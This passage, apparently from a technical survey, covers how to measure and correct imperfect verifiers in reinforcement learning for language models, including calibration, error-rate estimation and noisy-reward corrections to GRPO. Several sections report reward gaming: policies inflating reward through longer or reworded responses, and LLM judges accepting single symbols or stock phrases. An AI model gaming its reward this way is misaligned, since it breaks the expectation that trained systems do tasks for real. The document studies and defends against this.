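Across all responses, 70% of those that score 0.7 are correct, as are 30% of those that score 0.3. The ECE is 0 and J is 0.16, but the policy can still raise its reward by writing longer responses. If it writes only long ones, its mean score rises from 0.50 to 0.54 while its accuracy falls from 50% to 42%. The score then overstates accuracy by 12 points, so the shift in the policy has also left the verifier miscalibrated.

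*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) notes that LLM judges often favour longer responses regardless of quality. Its calibration method can use length as well as the score, and this improved the ranking of responses, which a function of the score alone couldn't have done. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar problem in a policy trained with GRPO on a process reward model's scores. When researchers rephrased the policy's responses, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of the gain had come from wording.

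### Two verifiers with equal gains in selection

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026; first appeared December 2025) provides the best-known evidence that calibration matters in training. Its verifiers judge coding agents without running any code. A language model reads the agent's whole session and final patch, then answers YES or NO to whether the patch resolves the issue. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

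A common test for such a verifier is best-of-N selection, in which it picks the highest-scoring of several attempts at each task. Shum and colleagues compared two early verifiers that did almost equally well on this test, then used each as the reward for training a policy.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from best-of-N selection | +4.7 points | +4.5 points |
| AUC | 0.764 | 0.669 |
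| ECE | 0.077 | 0.210 |
| Training | Steady improvement | Instability, then collapse |

Selection uses only the top score for each task, so selection results don't show how well a verifier scores the other attempts. In training, every score affects the update. Verifier B's top choice was right about as often as A's, but B often gave low scores to successful attempts and high scores to failed ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025) also found that selection and training have different requirements for a reward model. Scores on its benchmark strongly predicted best-of-N performance, but training results also depended on whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family.

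The experiment shows that best-of-N gains aren't enough to judge a verifier for training, but it doesn't show that poor calibration caused the collapse, because B also had a lower AUC and different training data. Both verifiers learned from 20,000 examples. A's had two successful attempts for every failed one and came from several policies and sources. B's had four failed attempts for every successful one, all from one source and from a model outside the family B would later judge.

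A lower AUC doesn't explain a collapse by itself either, since 0.669 is well above chance and random errors should only slow learning. Confident errors or a bias toward some type of response would be more likely causes. Shum and colleagues calculated AUC over all tasks together, so even A's 0.764 partly reflects how well its scores separate easy tasks from hard ones.

### What the mix of training examples changed

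Shum and colleagues also varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts in the verifier's training data while keeping the total fixed. They tested each verifier on 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using two policies. "Best of 32" is the share of tasks for which the verifier chose a successful attempt.

| Successes to failures | AUC: Flash | AUC: Max | ECE: Flash | ECE: Max | Best of 32: Flash | Best of 32: Max |
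|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

(Flash and Max are versions of Qwen3-Coder, which solve 51.6% and 67.0% of the tasks on a single attempt.)

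The ratio affected calibration much more than discrimination. ECE varied more than fourfold for both policies, while AUC varied by less than 0.03. A likely reason is that a verifier trained mostly on failures learns to predict failure, so its scores are too low for a policy that usually succeeds. That would also explain why ECE was larger for Max, the stronger policy, at the last three ratios. The trend isn't smooth, though, since calibration was better at 1:4 than at 1:2.

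These verifiers would have tested calibration better than A and B. The 1:2 and 1:4 verifiers, for instance, had the same AUC on Flash but different ECEs. Shum and colleagues compared them only on selection and did not train a policy on each.

Their comparison of data sources shows that one verifier can be worse calibrated than another but better at discrimination. On Flash, a verifier trained only on SWE-smith had an ECE of 0.033 and an AUC of 0.781. One trained only on SWE-rebench had a worse ECE (0.076) but a better AUC (0.814), and it was also better at selection (61.2% versus 58.4%).

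### A theoretical argument with a gap

An appendix to *SWE-RM* tries to derive the importance of each measure from the policy gradient. One minus the best-of-N success rate is the chance that an incorrect response gets the largest reward in its batch. One minus AUC is the share of pairs in which an incorrect response gets more reward than a correct one. (This ignores how much more, which is why J can be negative when AUC is above 0.5.)

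The argument about ECE compares the update from the score with the ideal update from the true label. For a response *y*, let *g*(*y*) be the change in parameters that makes *y* more likely. Shum and colleagues claim that if the score is calibrated, then:

E[*s* × *g*(*y*)] = E[*c* × *g*(*y*)]

Calibration alone doesn't imply this equation. A constant score equal to the share of correct responses is calibrated, but it makes the left side zero because *g* averages to zero over the policy's own responses. The right side, the direction that raises accuracy, is normally not zero. The equation would hold if the score were calibrated separately for every kind of response that the update can distinguish, including the long and short responses in the earlier example. A low ECE doesn't establish this much stronger condition.

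Miscalibration doesn't always make updates noisier, although the appendix also claims that it does. For example, halving a calibrated score makes it miscalibrated but cuts the variance of this update to a quarter. The proof leaves out a covariance term, which can be negative. The argument shows how miscalibration can bias an update, but it doesn't show that ECE measures the size of that bias.

### The gain from adding a score to test results

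The final verifier, SWE-RM, was trained on about 100,000 examples. On Flash, it had an AUC of 0.783 and an ECE of 0.051. Using it to choose the best of 32 attempts raised the success rate from 51.6% to 62.0%.

For training, Shum and colleagues added the verifier's score to the result of the task's tests. The reward was 1 plus the score if an attempt passed, the score alone if it failed, and the score minus 0.5 if it never finished. Since the score lies between 0 and 1, a failed attempt could never receive a higher reward than one that passed. The score mainly ranked attempts with the same result, which gave a training signal in groups where every attempt passed or every attempt failed.

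A policy trained on this combination solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained on test results alone, a difference of 15 tasks out of 500. The combination was also ahead on four other benchmarks, by 1.5 to 2.5 points, which makes a chance result less likely. Training on the score alone produced faster progress early on but worse results later.

When the verifier's score was the only reward, the policy trained with a poorly calibrated verifier scored 15.0% on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, compared with 31.3% for the policy trained with SWE-RM. But the poorly calibrated verifier had learned from only 5,000 examples and also had a lower AUC, so this comparison has the same confound as the one between A and B.

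### Attempts to isolate calibration

Comparing existing verifiers is unlikely to show whether calibration matters separately from accuracy, because verifiers that are better in one respect tend to be better in the other. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2 and found that well-calibrated models tended to be accurate, although the correlation was imperfect.

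*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) comes closer by comparing two ways of getting a score from the same base model. Both rewards were calibrated once, on answers from four other models, and stayed fixed while Qwen3-1.7B trained on them. Over the 25,600 responses in each run, the new method had an ECE of 0.074 and a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.141 and 0.106 for an ordinary judge. The better reward only partly led to a better policy, in part because some groups gave almost no usable signal under either reward.

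This is some evidence that halving ECE has a limited benefit. It still doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because two scores from the same base model can rank responses differently, and a lower Brier score can come from better ranking as well as better calibration.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that a calibration fitted to earlier responses becomes invalid as the policy changes, and that the same score can mean different things on coding and creative writing prompts. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the gap between the reward and the truth stayed flat, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. However, one small policy is a mild test of whether calibration lasts. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026) shows that a changing policy can also make AUC misleading enough to favour the wrong verifier.

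Using the policy's own confidence as the score would be riskier. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), GRPO training on ordinary correctness rewards raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on a set of competition problems, and the model became overconfident in wrong answers. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, leaving little difference between responses for GRPO to learn from.

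A cleaner experiment would train one policy on a verifier's raw scores and another on the same scores after a strictly increasing recalibration. The two sets of scores would start with the same AUC and differ only in their spacing. If the raw scores are merely too high or too spread out, GRPO should produce nearly the same policy from both. A large difference would be more likely if the verifier gives its highest scores to wrong responses, or if the developer turns the scores into verdicts at a fixed cut-off.

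## How can a verifier's error rates be measured?

To measure TPR and FPR, a developer needs responses that someone has labelled without relying on the verifier. The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample responses to the training prompts from the policy itself, with the settings that training will use.
2. Have people or a more reliable checker label each response without seeing the verifier's verdict.
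3. Run the verifier exactly as training will run it, including its answer extraction and time limits.
4. Calculate TPR and FPR separately.
5. Repeat the calculation for each level of prompt difficulty and each type of response.

A verifier's error rates depend on which model wrote the responses, so testing it on another model's mistakes measures a different FPR. The labels also have to be independent of the verifier's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether the titles that language models recommend exist in a catalogue, reports that its labelling form displayed the judge's verdict. Seeing the verdict nudges labellers to agree with the judge, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

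### Which responses to label

TPR depends only on correct responses and FPR only on incorrect ones, so a developer can label equal numbers of each even if the policy is usually wrong. For *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 responses per problem from each model, sorted them using the answer key, and gave the verifiers four correct and four incorrect responses from each problem where possible.

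Labelling equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses to each prompt also prevents differences in prompt difficulty from distorting J. For the earlier verifier that was more lenient on easy prompts, this would give a J of −0.1, the value that matters for GRPO, instead of the overall 0.38.

Without an answer key, the developer can sample responses by the verifier's verdict, have people label them, and reweight the results. Suppose the verifier accepts 300 of 1,000 responses, and people label 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones. Of these, 90 of the accepted responses and 5 of the rejected ones are correct. Each labelled acceptance represents three responses and each labelled rejection represents seven, so an estimated 270 accepted and 35 rejected responses are correct overall. TPR is therefore 270/305, or 0.89, and FPR is 30/695, or 0.04. Without reweighting, TPR would be overestimated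 as 90/95, or 0.95. If people labelled only accepted responses, the developer would learn the verifier's precision but not its TPR, because nobody would find the correct responses that the verifier rejected.

### An interval for Youden's index

If the developer labels *n*₁ correct and *n*₀ incorrect responses, and they are independent, the standard error of J is:

SE(J) = √(TPR(1 − TPR)/*n*₁ + FPR(1 − FPR)/*n*₀)

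With 200 correct and 200 incorrect responses, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, the standard error of J is √(0.00045 + 0.00105), or about 0.039. J is 0.60, and its 95% interval is 0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.039, or about 0.52 to 0.68. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many labels.

The width of the interval depends heavily on the balance between correct and incorrect responses in the labelled sample. If only 5% of the policy's responses are correct and the developer labels 400 at random, about 20 will be correct and 380 incorrect. For the same amount of labelling, the standard error rises to 0.071 and the interval widens to about 0.46 to 0.74.

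### Ruling out rare errors

The formula breaks down when the sample contains no errors, because it then gives a standard error of zero. A better approach is to find the highest error rate that could plausibly have produced no errors in *n* independent trials. The one-sided 95% limit is the rate *u* at which this would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *u*)^*n* = 0.05, so *u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent trials without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
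|---|---|
| 25 | 11.29% |
| 59 | 4.95% |
| 99 | 2.98% |
| 299 | 1.00% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

If *n* trials produce no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*. Ding and colleagues reran 59 accepted solutions under an offline grader, and none failed. That result is still consistent with a wrongful rejection rate as high as 4.95%, and ruling out a rate of 3% would have taken 99 trials without a failure. The same arithmetic applies to false positives. If 1% of a policy's incorrect responses use a shortcut that the verifier accepts, a random sample of 200 incorrect responses has a 13% chance of including none that use it.

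A developer can also search directly for exploitable errors. Gupta and Joshi describe tests in which researchers submitted single symbols and stock opening phrases to LLM judges instead of answers. The average false positive rate was 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. These tests reveal weaknesses that a random sample of a policy's normal responses would probably miss, but they don't estimate the false positive rate on those responses.

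### Why clustered responses count for less

Eight responses to one prompt often succeed or fail for the same reason, so they provide less information than responses to eight different prompts. If each prompt has *m* responses whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of responses divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With groups of eight and the correlation of 0.53 reported for one checker's failures, the divisor is 4.71, so 200 responses provide about as much information as 42 independent ones. If the same divisor applied to both error rates in the worked example, the interval for J would widen from 0.52–0.68 to about 0.44–0.76. It is therefore usually better to spread a fixed number of labels across more prompts.

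Ding and colleagues' 59 solutions came from only 25 tasks. If tasks are the independent units, the upper limit is 11.29%, and it applies to the share of tasks with a rejection instead of the share of solutions. Even if all 91 relevant tasks in their source had passed, the limit would have been 3.24%, so that dataset could not have ruled out a 3% rate per task.

A cluster bootstrap avoids having to estimate ρ. The developer draws prompts at random with replacement, keeps all the responses to each prompt together, recalculates J, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a cluster bootstrap with 82 scientific papers and 10,000 repetitions when estimating how often different reviewers made similar points.

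### Why a reference solution proves little

Developers often validate a test suite by checking that it passes the reference solution and fails an empty one, which tests only one correct and one incorrect response. The reference isn't a random correct response, since the tests are often written around it. Even if it were, one acceptance in one trial would rule out only a TPR below 5%, at 95% confidence. An empty response is also among the easiest mistakes to catch.

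*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Scale AI, a company that builds training tasks for AI agents. Coding models wrote 603 verifiers for office work, and all of them gave the reference answer full marks. The researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document for each of 38 tasks. None of the 38 verifiers failed the corrupted document. Twenty-five still gave it full marks, and the other 13 detected the error but lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because they averaged the failed check with many minor ones.

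Corrupting a key value is an easy way to find serious gaps, but it doesn't estimate FPR unless the policy makes the same mistake at a known rate. Shi and colleagues also report that their verifiers agreed with an AI judge on 99.5% of the items the judge had passed. This is a TPR with the judge as the reference, and it doesn't measure FPR, which depends on the items the judge failed.

### When the reference labels are wrong

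If labelling errors are independent of the verifier's errors, they make the verifier look worse than it is:

measured J = true J × (share of "correct" labels that are right + share of "incorrect" labels that are right − 1)

If 95% of the "correct" labels and 95% of the "incorrect" labels are right, a verifier with a true J of 0.60 has a measured J of 0.54. Labelling errors lower the measured J much more when correct responses are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses are correct, and the labeller mislabels 5% of the correct responses and 5% of the incorrect ones. On average, the labeller marks 47.5 correct responses and 47.5 incorrect ones as "correct", so only half of those labels are right. A perfect verifier would then have a measured TPR of 0.5 and a measured J of about 0.50.

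A developer who knows the labeller's error rates can correct for this. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two correction methods from medicine. In one example, a cell test had a J of 0.53 when measured against biopsies, which had a TPR of 0.74 and an FPR of 0.09. The better method raised the estimate of the test's J to 0.85. But that method sometimes gave rates below 0 or above 1 when less than 10% or more than 90% of cases were positive, and many training prompts fall in those ranges.

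Both methods failed when the test and the reference made related errors. Related errors are likely if one language model labels the responses and another verifies them. Shared mistakes look like correct verdicts, so the measured J can be too high instead of too low.

Having an expert check only the cases where the verifier and labeller disagree doesn't solve this. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that this practice gives biased estimates and is generally not recommended. The expert never sees an incorrect response that both accepted, so it is still counted as a true positive. Having the expert also check a random sample of the agreements would show how common such cases are.

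### Estimating the policy's accuracy from verdicts

Once a developer knows the verifier's error rates, they can estimate the policy's true accuracy from the share of responses it accepts. That share equals FPR + J × accuracy, so:

accuracy = (share accepted − FPR) / J

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, can also estimate a model's accuracy from a judge's acceptance rate. If the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, an acceptance rate of 60% implies an accuracy of (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this judge's raw acceptance rate overstates accuracy when the true value is below 75% and understates it when the true value is above 75%.

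The correction improves the estimate of average accuracy, but it doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong. It also magnifies uncertainty in the error rates, because it divides by J. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, error rates estimated from 200 correct and 200 incorrect responses give an accuracy of 50% ± 6 points for this judge, even with unlimited unlabelled responses. For a judge with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, J is 0.2 and the margin is ±24 points. With very few labels, the result can be absurd. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated one error rate from only three incorrect items, and three of the four corrected figures fell below zero.

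The correction is also unreliable if the error rates change. Suppose a developer measures a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 before training, when the policy's accuracy is 40%. During training, accuracy falls to 30% and FPR rises to 0.5. The verifier now accepts 62% of responses. Correcting this figure with the old rates gives an estimated accuracy of 53%, so the policy appears to have improved when it has become less accurate.

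Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. When the same judge error rates were used to correct two models' scores, the corrected comparison confidently favoured the worse model. Prediction-powered inference was more stable in Fiedler's simulations. It starts from the accuracy of a labelled sample of the current model's responses, then uses the verifier's verdicts on unlabelled responses to reduce the sampling error. It therefore needs new labels for each model or checkpoint.

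### Estimating error rates without labels

Latent-class methods estimate error rates from the verdicts of several verifiers, without labels. They treat correctness as an unobserved variable and find the error rates that best fit the pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene introduced an influential version in 1979 for clinicians who gave conflicting assessments. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the probability that each case is positive and re-estimating each clinician's error rates from those probabilities.

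For a single set of responses, the method needs at least three verifiers. Three verdicts form eight possible patterns, which give seven independent frequencies, matching the seven unknowns (the share of correct responses, three TPRs and three FPRs). Two verifiers give only three frequencies for five unknowns. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two are enough if they judge two populations with different shares of correct responses and each verifier's error rates are the same in both. Easy and hard prompts don't meet the condition on error rates, because Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers' TPR falls as problems get harder.

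Both methods in their basic form assume that the verifiers' errors are independent once correctness is fixed. If π is the share of correct responses, the covariance between two verifiers' verdicts is then:

J₁ × J₂ × π(1 − π)

Any agreement beyond chance therefore counts as evidence of accuracy. Suppose half of the responses are correct and three verifiers each have a J of 0.6. Without shared mistakes, each pair has a covariance of 0.09. If two of the verifiers are similar language models whose shared mistakes raise their covariance to 0.15, solving the three equations overestimates their J at 0.77 and underestimates the third verifier's at 0.46.

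Shared errors are common. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues, 2023) explains that severe disease is easier for every test to detect, so tests agree for reasons other than accuracy. Prompt difficulty could have the same effect on verifiers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier LLM judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

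In simulations with 500 patients and five tests, Keddie and colleagues found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates. They recommend models that allow for dependence, since these lose little precision. But such models have more unknowns, and with only three test results they need extra assumptions, such as that a reference test never gives a false positive. The verifiers must also all be measuring correctness. If they all reward a confident tone, the hidden variable may be confidence instead, and only labelled responses would reveal this.

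### Sampling error in calibration and flakiness

Expected calibration error averages absolute gaps, so chance gaps in different bins can't cancel out. If a bin contains *n* responses and the verifier is perfectly calibrated at a score of *s*, the expected gap is roughly:

0.8 × √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*)

With 200 responses spread evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated verifier would therefore have an ECE of about 0.07. With 2,000 responses, its ECE would be about 0.02. Some published differences between verifiers are no larger than this.

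Wide bins can hide miscalibration. Suppose half of the responses in a bin score 0.6 and are correct 80% of the time, while the other half score 0.8 and are correct 60% of the time. The mean score and the share correct are both 0.7, so the gap between them is zero despite serious miscalibration. Narrower bins would expose it, but each would contain fewer responses, so gaps due to chance would be larger.

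A developer can estimate how much of an ECE is due to chance by keeping the scores and replacing each label with a random one, which is "correct" with a probability equal to the score for that output. Repeating this many times gives the range of ECEs that a calibrated verifier would have with the same scores and bins. An observed ECE inside that range is not evidence of miscalibration.

Measuring flakiness requires no reference labels. Running the verifier twice on many responses is usually the best way to estimate the average rate, because flaky cases tend to be concentrated in a few responses. If a share *d* of *n* independent pairs of runs disagree, the standard error is √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*n*). If none disagree, the table of zero-error limits applies, so ruling out a 1% disagreement rate takes 299 pairs.

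Finding out whether one particular response gets flaky verdicts takes many more runs. If the verifier accepts it with probability *a*, the chance that *k* runs include both verdicts is:

1 − *a*^*k* − (1 − *a*)^*k*

If a verifier wrongly fails a response 10% of the time, three runs have only a 27% chance of revealing the problem, and a 95% chance takes 29 runs. If it wrongly fails the response 1% of the time, a 95% chance takes 299 runs. Some verifiers are so flaky that a few runs are enough. Shi and colleagues gave their production judge three identical copies of one output, and it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175.

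### How error rates change with the policy

Zhou and colleagues measured how a verifier's errors depend on the model it judges. They had 14 open models and GPT-4o verify one another's answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of incorrect mathematics responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a stronger model. This is the fall described earlier, and it compares two finished models rather than two stages of one training run.

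The researchers calculated these rates on problems where every model had made at least one mistake, so the models were compared on the same problems. Their explanation is that weak models contradict themselves or make basic arithmetic errors, while strong models make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. TPR rose slightly as the models got stronger, so the loss was mostly in catching errors.

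Problem difficulty mainly affected how often verifiers rejected correct answers. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. In 39.1% of the wrong rejections examined on hard problems, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake. An answer key removes this cause of error, so the results may not apply to verifiers that have one.

A judge's J can also vary between models of similar size. Fiedler had Gemma 4 31B judge answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics, J was 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen 2.5. In biology, it was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.19 to 0.51. Mistral Large, a judge from another family, had a similar gap in biology, so the gap is unlikely to be mainly due to Gemma 4 judging a model from its own family.

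There is less evidence from actual training. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained with a weak judge on medical questions. As training went on, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. This didn't happen with a stronger judge, so drift isn't inevitable.

A developer needs to relabel fresh responses at several checkpoints because the training record alone doesn't show which accepted responses are wrong. Small changes in J will still be hard to detect. With 200 correct and 200 incorrect responses at each of two checkpoints, and error rates like those in the worked example, the difference in J has a margin of error of about ±0.11. Finding 200 incorrect responses also takes more work late in training. If the policy is 90% accurate, a developer has to check about 2,000 random responses to find them.

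### What to report

Gupta and Joshi's October 2026 survey proposes a reporting protocol to make studies comparable:

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Version, answer-extraction settings, coverage and level of detail judged; the grader used for final evaluation, separately |
| Verifier errors | FPR and FNR, or J with an interval, on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training; the structure of the errors; adversarial tests of model-based verifiers; the rate of invalid responses |
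| Training | True correctness beside the training reward; final and best checkpoints; success with one attempt and with several; variation between seeds |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparisons with random rewards and format-only rewards; benchmarks newer than the model; tests for contamination; results by problem and category |
| Training without labels | Accuracy of the rewards, not only of the answers the model generates to use as labels |
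| Data | Audited reference labels; training examples from other models filtered by true correctness; released verdicts and code |

The fifth row is there to prevent a misleading figure. In one study in the survey, a model used its own majority answer as the label. At the start, only 37% of those labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers differed from the wrong majority answer and so correctly received no reward.

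The protocol lets authors report J without reporting both error rates, and it doesn't cover flakiness or calibration. Authors could cover flakiness by reporting how often two runs of the verifier on the same response disagree, and whether those runs used the same machine. If the reward is a score, they could also report its expected calibration error (ECE), the bins used to compute it, and the number of responses in each bin.

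## When should a verifier be used, corrected or rejected?

A developer who has measured a verifier's error rates can use them to correct its rewards. Let *r* be 1 if the verifier accepts a response and 0 if it rejects it, and let *c* be 1 if the response is correct and 0 if not. If errors are random, the average verdict is:

E[*r* | *c*] = FPR + J × *c*

Solving for *c* gives the backward correction:

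corrected reward = (*r* − FPR) / J

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, J is 0.6, so an accepted response gets a reward of 0.7/0.6, or +1.17, and a rejected one gets −0.3/0.6, or −0.50. Correct responses then average 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.50 = 1, and incorrect ones average 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.50 = 0. A perfect verifier would give the same averages, so the correction is unbiased.

Single rewards become noisier, because dividing by J divides the variance by J²:

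- correct responses: TPR(1 − TPR) / J²
- incorrect responses: FPR(1 − FPR) / J²

In the example, these variances are 0.25 and 0.58. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, J is 0.2 and both variances are 6. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 2.4, while the average rewards of correct and incorrect responses differ by only 1. The correction does not change the signal-to-noise ratio and adds no information about any response.

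The idea is older than RLVR. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, by Cai and colleagues, traces it to work on noisy labels. In 2013, Natarajan and colleagues showed how to use known error rates to turn the loss on noisy labels into an unbiased estimate of the true loss, and in 2017 Patrini and colleagues developed related corrections for deep networks. Wang, Liu and Li brought the approach to reinforcement learning in 2020 with *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, which corrected the rewards of agents in control tasks by inverting a matrix of error rates. For two outcomes, the determinant of that matrix is J, so it can't be inverted when J is 0.

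### Why GRPO cancels the correction

The backward correction only shifts and rescales the verdicts, and GRPO's normalization undoes both changes, as it did with miscalibrated scores. In a group of eight with two acceptances, rewards of +1.17 and −0.50 produce advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

Gupta and Joshi write that researchers therefore apply corrections after group normalization. More precisely, the two main papers drop or replace the division by the group's standard deviation. Cai and colleagues subtract the average corrected reward of the other responses in the group, then divide by a fixed or slowly changing scale. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, by El Mansouri and colleagues, applies the correction to Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For ordinary GRPO, the paper divides by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be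 if every verdict were correct.

That estimate is unreliable in small groups. If the verifier accepts two responses out of eight and its FPR is 0.3, it has accepted fewer than the 2.4 it would accept on average if all eight were wrong. The estimated share of correct responses is then −8%, and the estimated variance is also slightly negative. The algorithm substitutes a small positive number, and the size of the update depends on which number is used.

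In Dr. GRPO, the corrected advantage is the uncorrected one divided by J. If the developer uses one value of J for every prompt, the correction gives the reward 1/J times as much weight against the KL penalty. A developer could make the same change without measuring any errors, by weakening the penalty and raising the learning rate. The correction does more when J varies between prompts. If J is 0.9 on algebra and 0.3 on geometry, dividing by the separate values restores the weight geometry had lost. *Noise-corrected GRPO* uses a single pair of error rates in its experiments and leaves this refinement to future work.

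### The forward correction

The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. It replaces the advantage with a weight of FNR for an accepted response and FNR − 1 for a rejected one. With the same example rates, the weights are +0.1 and −0.9, and their averages are:

- correct responses: 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0
- incorrect responses: 0.3 × 0.1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = −0.6, which is −J

Incorrect responses lose probability on average, and correct ones gain it because probabilities must sum to one. The method never divides by J, so its updates don't grow when J is small.

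Both weights equal *r* − TPR, which is the reward minus a constant. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, so even a wrong estimate of the FNR would give the right average direction. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the constant still matters in finite batches and when clipping takes effect. It also matters when the verifier rejects every response in a group, because GRPO then makes no update from the reward, while the forward correction lowers the probability of every response.

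During training, a random tenth of the rule checker's rejections goes to TinyV, a small model that rechecks rejected answers, to estimate the false negative rate (FNR). Suppose the rule checker accepts 400 of 1,000 responses and rejects 600. If TinyV rechecks 60 of the rejections and accepts 12, or 20%, then an estimated 120 of the 600 are false negatives. The estimated FNR is 120/(400 + 120), or about 0.23. This assumes that TinyV is right and that the rule checker accepts no wrong answers.

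### What the corrections gained

Cai and colleagues first added random errors to accurate rewards, with a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2. Both corrections brought performance close to the level reached with the accurate rewards. Training without correction also hurt performance outside mathematics. Llama-3.2-3B's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, but was 73.8% with the backward correction.

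They then made the false negatives depend on the answer's format, as in the simulated verifier described earlier. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% after training with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. These gains are hard to attribute to the removal of bias, because neither correction treats the formats differently. J was also positive for both formats, so the theory predicts that uncorrected training would improve the model slowly, not make it worse. The corrected runs also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which may explain part of the difference.

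With a real rule checker, the gains were smaller. The table gives average accuracy on the same six benchmarks:

| Model | Untrained | Rule checker | LLM judge | Rule checker and TinyV | With forward correction too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
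| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction beat the plain rule checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. TinyV without the correction did worse than the rule checker for three of the four models, possibly because it checked only a tenth of the rejections, so two responses with the same correct answer could get different rewards.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* varied the amount of random error. These are final accuracies on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO:

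| J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

Correction helped in every row, but it recovered only part of the loss when J was low. For Llama, three corrected runs beat training on perfect rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization. A simpler possibility is that the KL penalty was originally too strong relative to the reward for this model, and dividing by J gave the reward more weight. Multiplying the perfect rewards by 1/J would test this.

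With real reward models, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K under Dr. GRPO, and 0.1 to 1.5 points on programming problems. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried the backward correction with ordinary GRPO normalization, which cancels the correction and so should train the policy in practically the same way as no correction. With one reward model, the corrected run finished at 72.8% and the uncorrected run at 76.5%. They take this as evidence that correcting the mean alone does harm. I think variation between runs is the likelier cause, which would make gains of two or three points hard to tell from chance.

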